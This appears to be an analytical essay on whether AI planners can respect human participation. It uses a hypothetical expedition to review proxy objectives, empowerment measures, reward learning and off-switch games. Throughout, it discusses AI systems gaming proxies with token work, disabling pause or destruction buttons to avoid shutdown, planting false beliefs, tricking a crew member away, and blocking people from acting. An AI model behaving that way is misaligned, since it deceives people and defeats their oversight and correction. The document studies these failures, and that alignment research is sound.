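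A third form is dependence created on purpose. The planner might leave out an automatic valve so that somebody has to turn a handle every four hours. This is harder to detect than an invented task, because the mission would fail if the crew stopped. Someone who slept through a shift might get everyone killed. Suits's golfers also work around unnecessary obstacles, but they know about the obstacles and accept them, much as a crew would if it voted to keep the valve manual. A crew that believed no automatic valve existed would be mistaken about why they were needed.

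Token work affects some objectives much more than others. The table shows true utility under two measurements, one that counts only real participation and one that also counts token work.

| Objective | Only real participation counts | Token work also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 10 | 10 |
| Results + 0.1 × participation | 10.95 | 7.76 |
| Results + participation | 14.14 | 1.98 |
| Results, with participation at least 6 | 14 | 10.04 |

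The objective with the correct weight is best when the measurement is accurate and by far the worst when it isn't. When it's inaccurate, the optimiser produces about 99 units of token work and less than one unit each of results and participation, because more token work always earns more points. A minimum limits the waste, since token work earns nothing once the measurement reaches 6. Designers who prefer a weight could get similar protection by capping the points that measured participation can earn.

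Auditors can help by making token work use more of the budget, for example by asking crew members to explain what each task is for. But the increase has to be very large. If token work used as much of the budget as real participation, with t² in place of t²/100, the planner would still meet half the requirement with it, because budget use grows with the square of each amount and an even split therefore uses the least. True utility would be 12.06. If token work used ten times as much as real participation, p would rise to about 5.45 and true utility to 13.66.

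Token work is less likely to satisfy several measurements than one. Neth mentions that machine-learning researchers sometimes use a set of proxies and make sure a system does well on all of them. The expedition's designers could count the crew's working hours, ask them how much they had decided and check how often the planner changed a plan at their request. Neth cautions that a set of proxies can still omit something nobody can measure. The crew's understanding of their work may be one such thing.

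### Putting one value first

Designers who refuse to trade one value against the other can rank them. If results come first and participation only breaks ties, the planner chooses m = 10 and p = 0, because only one plan has m = 10 and there is no tie to break. If participation comes first, the planner chooses p = 10 and m = 0, and the crew do all the work but bring back no cores. True utility is 10 in both cases. The second plan may be worse than that, because it is hard to see how people can contribute to a result that doesn't exist.

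If participation comes first and token work counts as participation, the planner gives up all its results to produce about 99.5 units of token work. True utility is then about 1, lower than for any objective in the table.

Strict priority does less harm when the value ranked first has a natural limit. Suppose the crew need sleep and can't raise p above 8. A planner that puts participation first gets p to 8 and spends the rest of the budget on results, so m is 6 and true utility is 14.

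The designers could also allow some slack by putting results first but letting the planner give up a tenth of them for the crew's sake. The planner then keeps m at 9 and raises p to 4.36, for a true utility of 13.36. The gain in p is large because the last few units of results use a large share of the budget.

### Leaving participation as it is

All these designs require somebody to mention participation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. By their Proposition 2, designers can then choose a proxy such that any gain in it is an equal gain in true utility. The proxy is the true utility function with each unmentioned attribute fixed at its starting value. Because the robot never changes those attributes, the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot can reach.

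On the expedition, such a planner keeps p at 6 and raises m to 8. A minimum of 6 would give the same plan, but here nobody has to choose that minimum. From the poorer start, with m and p both at 4, the planner keeps p at 4 and raises m to 9.17.

But if the expedition starts at m = 6 and p = 0, with the crew asleep, the planner raises m to 10 and never wakes them. Holding participation constant can preserve a shared endeavour, but it can't start one or let one grow. If an apprentice joins the expedition knowing nothing about drilling, the planner would have to prevent her from learning in order to keep her participation constant.

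Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to make a robot avoid changing attributes that are numerous and unknown. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with impact penalties, which discourage change in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed giving an AI system a large penalty based on how far the likely states of the world differ from what they would be if the system had never existed. Other researchers have tried learning a penalty from demonstrations.

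A simple version shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the planner maximises

m − k[(m − 6)² + (p − 6)²],

so that it loses points for moving either attribute away from its starting value. With k = 1, it raises m only to 6.5 and leaves p at 6, for a true utility of 12.5. With k = 0.25, it reaches m = 8 and p = 6, for 14. With k = 0.01, it raises m to 9.94 and cuts p to about 1.07, for 11.01. A strong penalty makes the planner nearly useless and a weak one lets it take the crew's work away, so the designers have to choose k about as carefully as they would have to choose a weight.

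The penalty also depends on what the world is compared with. If the comparison is with the starting state, a planner loses points for waking a sleeping crew. If it is with a world that has no planner, the penalty protects people's part in the expedition when they would have run it themselves, but discourages the planner from taking them along when they would have stayed at home.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by combining freezing with regular revisions of the proxy. At each step, people put two attributes into the proxy, the ones for which a unit of budget changes true utility the most and the least, and the robot keeps everything else constant. They prove that this process converges to the best feasible state under assumptions that include diminishing benefits and rising costs.

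For example, give the expedition a third attribute, the crew's rest, r. True utility is m + p + r, and the sum of the three squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the expedition starts with m = 9, p = 3 and r = 3. Results have the lowest sensitivity, so people put results and participation into the proxy, and the planner brings both to 6.75. Rest now has the highest sensitivity, so the next proxy contains results and rest, and the planner brings both to 5.22. After a few more rounds, all three are close to 5.77, and true utility has risen from 15 to 17.32.

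This process can begin a shared endeavour, because the sensitivity of participation becomes enormous as p approaches 0 and people would add it to the proxy at once. But they would have to be able to measure every attribute and know which mattered most at the time. Neth objects that if people can measure everything, it isn't clear why they need a proxy.

### Optimising less hard

Another approach is to leave the objective imperfect and pursue it less hard. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. It introduces Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, which ranks the available actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

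The top fraction, q, is taken from some ordinary set of actions, such as the plans that human expedition leaders have drawn up. If a plan has probability ε of being drawn at random from that set, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most ε/q. Suppose one plan in 1,000 excludes the crew and produces the most results. A maximiser always picks that plan, while a quantiliser that draws from the top tenth picks it one time in 100. Reducing q improves the average results but weakens the protection, and with q at one in 1,000 the quantiliser picks the same plan as the maximiser.

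Repeated choices weaken the protection too. If the planner chooses a new plan every day for 90 days, and each plan has a 1% risk of excluding the crew, there is about a 60% chance that they are excluded on at least one day. This may not matter much if they can go back to work the next morning, but it would matter if the planner had sent them home.

A quantiliser also copies the habits of the people whose plans it draws on. If expedition leaders have always left the cook out of discussions, the planner will probably do the same. And since it picks from the plans that achieve the most, it will tend to favour leaders who gave their crews little to do. Cross and colleagues still suggest quantilisers as a possible way forward, partly because one might be easier to correct than a maximiser, which might try to prevent correction.

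In what Neth calls "chill optimization", designers run a maximiser until things start getting worse, switch it off, look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. If the expedition's designers use results as the proxy and notice the decline once true utility has fallen by half a unit from its peak of 14, they stop the planner at m = 8.86 and p = 4.64, which is still much better than the start.

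Chill optimisation can also protect against token work, as long as people judge how things are going by something other than the measurement the planner maximises. A crew who sign 200 forms a day will probably know something is wrong even if their participation score is excellent. The strategy may still fail, though. Neth points out that true utility may start falling immediately, and that the system has to let people switch it off. He thinks ensuring that they can is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

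Maier and colleagues would rather set a limit in advance, because nobody can predict when a proxy will start to fail. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the complexity of what a model can represent. They also argue that training almost never produces a system that exactly satisfies its objective, because the model's capacity is limited, the data are finite and the optimisation is only approximate. A planner trained to maximise m + p would therefore pursue something slightly different, and nobody could be sure that the difference favoured the crew.

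### Can an optimiser respect anything?

A quantiliser isn't a pure optimiser, and neither is a maximiser that people keep interrupting. Whether a pure optimiser could respect participation depends partly on what "respect" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes respect as behaviour from respect as an attitude. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras respects the limit in his behaviour but not in his attitude. A pure optimiser can respect a minimum level of participation in much the same way, but, as in the example of token work, this may be worth very little to the crew.

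In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) draws a distinction that helps to explain what is missing. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible overall, while instantiating it, which he had earlier called honouring it, means acting on it in one's own conduct. Suppose two pacifists care only about non-violence. One honours it and never uses violence, even if this means more violence in the world. The other promotes it and would fight a war to end all wars. Two such pacifists often agree in practice. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

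The same difference could arise on the expedition. Suppose an experienced geologist dominates every discussion. If the planner sent her to a distant camp on a false pretext, the four other members would speak up and make decisions, and total participation would rise. A planner that promotes participation would therefore send her away, and a pure optimiser seems able only to promote. One that honours participation wouldn't trick anyone out of their part in the work, even if the others stayed quiet as a result.

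Consequentialists can reply that the four quiet members matter too. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, argues that consequentialists have their own idea of respect, in which every person's good has an equal claim on us. For each case critics can cite where consequentialism justifies manipulating somebody, Railton thinks a consequentialist can cite one where the critic's rules leave people worse off than they need be.

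They can also reply that honouring a value is itself a kind of promotion. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, says that telling an agent to honour respect amounts to telling it to promote respect in its own actions instead of respect overall. The designers could therefore penalise the planner for each person it tricks, and a large enough penalty would make it leave the geologist where she was. But it would still trick one person today to avoid having to trick three next week.

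A footnote in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* describes a stricter view that rules this out by requiring an agent to honour the value at every moment, even if the agent then honours it less over its whole life. The designers could imitate this by removing every plan that involves a trick today, then letting the planner compare the rest. The planner would still choose the highest-scoring plan left, which might get rid of the geologist in a way the designers hadn't thought to count as a trick.

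Pettit also suggests that some consequences of an act depend on the disposition behind it, and that consequentialists should count these when they judge the act. For example, if someone helps you because they care about you as a friend, they give you friendship as well as help. If Pettit is right, a crew could do the same jobs under two planners and be better off under the one that included them out of respect.

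A pure optimiser can't easily guarantee lasting participation. It includes the crew only while the plan that includes them has the highest score, so a slightly better drill could lead it to exclude them. A planner with a settled disposition to include people would keep including them even when another plan scored a little higher, so it wouldn't be a pure optimiser.

Consequentialists don't have to want a pure optimiser. Pettit says that consequentialism judges choices by the value they promote, but doesn't require people to calculate that value each time they choose. He cites the nineteenth-century writer John Austin, who said that no sensible utilitarian expected a lover to think of the common good while kissing his mistress. Similarly, designers who want to promote both results and participation can conclude that a planner with a settled habit of including people would do this better than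 one that calculates each time whether to include them. It is a separate question whether a machine can also have a respectful attitude, and some crews might be content with the habit.

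## Would maximising human agency protect participation?

Anyone who adds participation to a planner's objective has to define and measure it, and giving people token work can inflate the measurement. Some researchers would instead reward a machine for what people can do. A crew who can bring about many results can pursue whatever they turn out to want, so nobody has to list their goals in advance. The best-known measure of this ability is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005.

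### Influence in bits

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Suppose the planner takes the ship to whichever of four drill sites the crew choose. Someone who later saw only the ship's position could work out which of four orders the crew had given, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. On full autopilot, the ship goes to the same site whatever the crew do, so its position reveals nothing about their actions and they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states provides log₂ N bits, and describes empowerment as a measure of possibility.

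*Empowerment* (2013), a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, counts only influence that the agent can later perceive. Extra actions with the same effect add nothing. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Jung, Polani and Stone imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked actions at random, it would nearly always reach the first state, and its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information. If it used the last action half the time, they would carry 1 bit. Empowerment is the maximum, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. A planner therefore can't raise the crew's score by giving them more ways to approve the same plan.

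### The cabin lights

A planner that maximises the crew's empowerment can still leave them out of the mission's decisions. Suppose it can let them either choose among four drill sites or adjust cabin lights that have sixteen settings. The choice of site gives them log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment and the lights give them log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the planner keeps the ship on autopilot and lets the crew adjust the lights.

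Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the measure can score useless controls above useful ones by any margin. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. A helpful robot lets the person reach any goal at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. An unhelpful robot blocks every goal but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that the AI model Claude carried out the paper's derivations, but anyone can check this count by hand.

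One remedy is to count only control over certain parts of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent wants to control. If the sensor registers the ship's position but not the lights, the sites are worth 2 bits and the lights are worth nothing. But somebody has to choose the sensor, and anything it doesn't register becomes an unmentioned attribute.

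Empowerment also doesn't register whether controls are labelled correctly. If the labels on the four site buttons were swapped so that every label was wrong, the crew would still have 2 bits of empowerment, but they would keep arriving at the wrong site until they worked out what each button did.

### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure of which goals people can reach. For each goal in a wide set, the machine estimates V, the probability that a person would reach that goal if they tried, allowing for mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power is then

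W = log₂ (sum of V² over all the goals).

Squaring V gives more weight to goals that a person can reach reliably, so two goals that are certain to be reachable give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. The machine does not need to infer which goal the person actually has.

If the possible goals are to drill at each of the four sites, a crew who control the ship have 2 bits. A crew who control only the lights have 0, because the ship reaches the same site whatever they do. Crossed wires also lower the score, because the crew don't get what they aim for. However, if each pattern of lights also counts as a goal, the crew who control the lights again score higher, with about 4.09 bits to 2.32. Heitzig and Potham want the set of goals to be very wide, and suggest deriving it from what AI language models have learned about what people generally want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues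 warn that a robot maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of goals.

The measure does take account of human error. A planner that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as it could, but people given more options are more likely to pick one they didn't want. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want. With β = 2, this is about six.

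*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, applies the idea to commands. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses a little from each delay, the robot's best choice is to ask for confirmation once. Asking raises the person's chance of getting what they want, after a small deduction for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A robot that maximised empowerment instead would have no reason to ask.

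### Can a helpful system leave people with fewer options?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that agency needs its own term even when a system faithfully does what people intend. Intentions can change, and a system that influences them may find it easier to satisfy people who want simpler and more predictable things. Mitelut and colleagues describe such a system as choosing the action a that maximises

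E(H(a), I),

where I is what the person intends, H(a) is the person's evaluation of the action, and E is how acceptable the system expects the action to be. Nothing in this expression counts the options that the person will have next year.

They define agency, F, as the sum of f(g) over the goals available to a person, where f(g) depends on how much a goal contributes to long-term well-being and on whether the person can achieve it. Their proposed system maximises

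E(H(a), I) + K(a),

where K(a) predicts agency after the action. In K, a goal that keeps or increases its value counts in full, while the system multiplies the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. For several people, K adds up the values of everyone's goals.

Mitelut and colleagues introduce the penalty because large gains in some goals could otherwise justify losing others completely, but their formula doesn't prevent this as written. Suppose a crew have two goals worth 5 each, and a plan would raise the first to 11 and put the second out of reach. An unreachable goal is presumably worth 0, and multiplying 0 by any penalty factor still gives 0. The plan therefore scores 11, compared with 10 for leaving both goals alone. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would work better. At 2 points per unit lost, the plan would score 11 − 10 = 1.

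Their simulations examine how a system's advice and a person's wishes affect each other. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four options that pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so each is worth 1 on average. An AI system watches 10,000 choices and updates its estimates of what the options are worth, which fluctuate by chance. Over ten runs, it rated the first option best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%.

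In the second simulation, the value of each option to the person drifts at random, and the person keeps using all four options. The third adds an AI system that recommends the option it estimates the person values most and slightly raises that option's value. Each nudge is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but the person ends up choosing a single option. The effect is weaker but still present when the system has information only about the person's initial values.

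Small nudges add up if they all go the same way. After 10,000 random steps of size 1 up or down, a value will typically be about 100 from where it started, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in the same direction will move it by 50. Similarly, a planner that recommended the northern route every morning might end the crew's interest in other routes without forbidding them.

But Mitelut and colleagues assumed that advice changes what people value, and didn't measure how much it does in real people. They also tested a cap on how far the system could shift a value, rather than the remedy in their formula. The cap preserved the person's choices, which supports limits on influence but doesn't show whether a system could calculate K.

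### Assistants that try to empower people

Empowerment is hard to compute exactly except in small environments, so researchers train assistants on approximations. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) used the variety of final states a person would reach by acting at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate how actions affect later states. Both methods have let an assistant help without inferring the person's goal, mostly in simple grids and environments like video games.

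In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. They reasoned that people have little influence over what comes next when they type predictable code, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when there is a real choice to make. To train it, they took programs that people had written, picked a point in each, and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest stretch of that text whose probability stayed above a threshold.

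In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a second language model played the programmer. On average, it solved difficult problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

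These results suggest that people like an assistant that stops at the right time. They are weaker evidence about participation, because a decision can be predictable and still matter to the person making it. If the crew have voted to continue for 30 mornings in a row, tomorrow's vote is easy to guess. An assistant trained this way might cast it for them, although voting may be the part of the day they care about most.

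Heitzig and Potham tested their measure on a small grid where a locked door separated one simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square this was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the method can work in a very simple case. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to make it fail.

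Their robot maximises softly, meaning it favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the best one. They chose this partly in case their measure leaves out some important aspect of power. So even they would rather not give this objective to a pure optimiser.

### Whose agency?

An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grids, each containing a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to help the user. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Yang and colleagues then checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. For each kind of assistant, the table gives the share of its 100 grids in which this happened.

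| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm anyone. In one grid, a bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably because they treated its movements as interference. Those that maximised empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it. On the expedition, a planner that served only the leader might treat the cook similarly.

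Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 grids where helping the user had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The experiments used simulated people who didn't adapt to the assistant, so the percentages may not apply to real crews. They do show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without being malicious or having a badly measured objective.

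Heitzig and Potham would give more weight to people with little power. Their total rises as the sum of 2^(−ξW) over everyone falls, where W is a person's power in bits, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those who have least. In 2025 they set ξ to 1, so that no gain to one other person could outweigh the loss of someone's last two-way choice, though gains to several people still could. Suppose each of five crew members has 1 bit, or one two-way choice, which makes the sum 2.5. If the planner removes the geologist's last choice and raises the other four to 2 bits each, the sum falls to 2, so the planner prefers to do this. By a result in their 2026 paper, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 5, or about 2.32, to ensure that no gain to the other four could outweigh her loss.

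### Options without participation

Even a perfect measure of agency would leave out much of what participation requires. Suppose the machine can fetch a core from any of the four sites without fail. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a crew who can order any core have 2 bits of power. If the crew drill by hand and succeed 80% of the time, they have about 1.36 bits. A planner maximising this measure would therefore take over the drilling and let the crew place orders. The crew would have more power but do less of the work.

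Defenders of the measure can add goals about how things happen, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. One of their examples is to eat an apple after finishing the coffee, and "drill this core ourselves" would be the same kind of goal. With four such goals added, a planner that can fetch every core scores about 2.71 bits if it leaves the manual controls unlocked and 2 bits if it locks them.

This is an improvement, and it protects the crew's ability to step in, which a record of past events can't capture. But the planner gets the same 2.71 bits if the crew never touch the drill. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that none of the quantities they study is the amount of control a person exerted. Somebody also had to think of adding goals about drilling by hand, so participation still has to be specified.

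A planner can also raise everyone's agency by ending the shared endeavour. Suppose five crew members choose between two routes by majority vote. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote carries only about 0.10 bits of information about the route taken. If the planner sends the members to five separate camps and lets each choose a route, each member's choice carries 1 bit about their own route. A planner that maximises individual empowerment will therefore split them up, even though discussing such decisions together may have been much of the reason they came.

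Heitzig and Potham mention measuring what groups can achieve as well as what individuals can. This would help if some cores were too heavy for one person to lift. It wouldn't help with the two routes, because five people in separate camps can still all choose the same route. The group measure gives shared work instrumental value, protecting it when it makes more goals reachable.

Measures of agency handle delegation better than an objective that rewards participation directly. A cook who would rather not cook can hand the galley to the machine without losing power, provided he can have it back, whereas a planner that maximises m + p would have a reason to keep him cooking. Irreversible decisions are harder for these measures. If the crew want to send the ship home and stay for the winter, a planner that values their future options has a reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham reply that their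 robot would eventually obey, because people who could never carry out such a decision would have less power.

The designers can also address the worry that people will lose their skills by making the planner assume that it may fail. Suppose it expects to break down on one job in ten. A crew who are in practice, and succeed 80% of the time by hand, then have about 1.94 bits, while a crew who have forgotten how to drill have 1.70. This gives the planner a reason to let the crew practise, though the reason is weaker if the planner is more reliable.

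Heitzig and Potham also make less welcome predictions. They expect their robot to let people pause it in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because it could never help them again. If it calculated that it was useful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made their goals easier to reach, so a crew could gain power while knowing less about what they were doing together. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when this increased people's total power. Someone who thinks participation requires understanding one's part would probably still object to the false beliefs.

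There are reasons to use these measures even if agency and participation are different things. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. A crew with real options can also insist on taking part. To protect participation, agency may work better as a constraint than as a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue another objective provided that people's long-term power never falls, although it might sometimes find no plan that meets this condition.

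They also suggest a compromise in which the machine starts with no idea what people want and gradually gives more weight to the goals people seem to have. If the crew kept choosing to drill by hand when the machine could have done it for them, the machine would give more weight to their ability to do so.

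## Could a machine learn the value from people, or read it in plain words?

A machine that gives weight to the goals people seem to have must first infer them, usually from what people choose. In reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour or written answers, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. Designers then train an agent to earn as much of that reward as it can. Companies train chatbots with a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward learning looks promising for participation because the crew would only have to choose between ways of running the expedition, without needing a formula for what they value.

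The trouble is that people choose things partly for what they lead to.

### Means that look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She could make the same choice because she prefers the taste of vegetables or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

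The standard algorithm assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends. They prove that the algorithm then learns each state's value instead of its reward, if each clip shows a single step, the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited. A state's value includes the rewards people expect to follow from it. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

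Their three-state example shows how much harm this can do. In a version set on the ice, the crew wait in a hut for the weather to clear, haul sledges to the drill site, drill a core and return to the hut. A turn of waiting is worth 0, a turn of hauling −1 and a turn of drilling 20. On each turn in the hut, they have a 1-in-100 chance of leaving.

The right policy is to leave whenever possible, haul and then drill. On average, the crew spend 100 turns waiting for each turn of hauling and each turn of drilling, so they earn

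(20 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.19 per turn.

Suppose the learned reward function gives a reward of 1 for hauling, because the algorithm observed people choosing to haul. A planner that keeps the crew hauling forever gets 1 per turn. If it lets them drill, it gets 21 over 102 turns, or about 0.21 per turn, because drilling sends them back to the hut for a long wait. So it keeps them hauling, and their true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible result.

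| Reward function | Waiting | Hauling | Drilling | What the planner does | True reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | Hauls, then drills | 0.19 |
| Small error in learning | 0 | 1 | 20 | Hauls forever | −1 |
| Learned from single steps | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | Hauls forever | −1 |

In the last row, hauling looks nearly as good as drilling because anyone who is hauling will be drilling on the next turn. But a far smaller error would also keep the crew hauling. The learned reward for hauling only has to exceed about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for drilling, and a learned reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value would meet that condition.

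According to Marklund and colleagues, a situation is this sensitive when the rewarding state is hard to return to and some state on the way to it is easy to stay in but worse than average. They prove the result only for their small example, but cite a similar failure in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the level ends once the player gets the key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

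They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask a patient to delay washing for a minute, then gradually for longer. A machine that has learned to reward the one-minute exercise could repeat it indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward.

### Mistaking why the crew take part

Participation often has both of these features. Decisions that change an expedition are rare, but the crew can hold meetings, lessons and drills on any afternoon. Suppose they rehearse crevasse rescues every week. They find it cold and tedious, but they choose it over playing cards because it may save somebody one day. An algorithm that treats the rehearsals as an end in themselves will reward them, and the planner may then schedule them every day. The crew would constantly be taking part in something, but they would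 have less time for the work that the rehearsals were meant to make safe.

A planner told to train the crew and then hand over the drill could go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues describe a system whose users want it to shut down. It learns to value the steps towards shutdown, so it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. The planner might likewise keep training the crew well for years and never hand over the drill.

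The opposite mistake is to treat participation as a means when the crew value it for its own sake. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose that in the first season the crew can drill eight cores by hand and the machine can drill only seven, so the crew choose to drill by hand. That choice is fully consistent with an algorithm's assumption that they care only about cores. In the second season the machine can drill nine, so the planner gives it the job. If drilling is worth more to the crew than one extra core, the planner has made a mistake that could not have been detected from the first season's choices.

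A designer can separate the two explanations by offering the crew a choice, such as nine cores drilled by machine or eight drilled by hand. But a crew who expect the machine to break down might drill by hand just to get more cores, so the algorithm has to account for their beliefs as well as their choices. The standard algorithm tends to treat a desire for results as a desire to take part, because it combines what people expect an activity to achieve with what they get from doing it. A designer who corrects for this by crediting everything possible to results will tend to make the opposite mistake.

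Some problems would remain even with better data. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make AI ethical, because people can choose badly. Designers also have to decide whose choices to use. A planner trained on the sponsor's choices may learn that cooks belong in the galley, but if it is trained on the crew's choices, and they have been handing jobs to the machine because they are tired, it may learn that they would rather not take part.

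### A machine that is unsure what people want

Reward learning usually happens first and optimisation afterwards, by which time the agent treats the learned reward as settled. In an assistance game, the machine stays uncertain. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person and an assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward,

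R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the assistant's action, and θ is the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer θ from the person's behaviour. It gains nothing by fooling the person into approving of its work, because its reward depends on the real goal, not on approval.

It also has a reason to ask. Suppose a core is worth 2 if the machine drills it. If the crew care about drilling, a core they drill themselves is worth 3, and otherwise it is worth 1 because they are slower. A planner that thinks these equally likely expects 2 whichever it chooses. If it asks first, it expects

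½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

The formula can account for participation, since the reward can depend on aᴴ, the person's own actions. But the designers must include the possibility that people care about doing the drilling themselves. If the planner starts out certain that only cores matter, it will never have a reason to ask, and no evidence will change that, because a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The designers can therefore still leave participation out, now from the list of things people might want rather than from the objective.

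Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, where a person has to build a particular house and the assistant doesn't know which. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with about ten in earlier assistance games. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then searches through possible futures to choose its own actions. The researchers trained it with a simulated builder, based partly on recordings of five people.

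With the simulated builder, the assistant cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 245 to 179, and built about 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%. Real people then built the same house alone and with several different assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of five. The new assistant averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it would remove the other excess blocks.

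In this experiment, an assistant does well if the house gets finished with fewer human actions, which is a sensible way to test whether a machine can infer a goal. But many people play Minecraft because they like building, and the reward counts a correct block the same no matter who places it. The assistant therefore had no reason to leave people the parts they would have enjoyed, and nobody measured whether it did.

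Laidlaw and colleagues tried to get an earlier algorithm to help more by rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### Will the machine take no for an answer?

Supporters of assistance games hope that uncertainty will also make machines let people stop them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options, and it is better when the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

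*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

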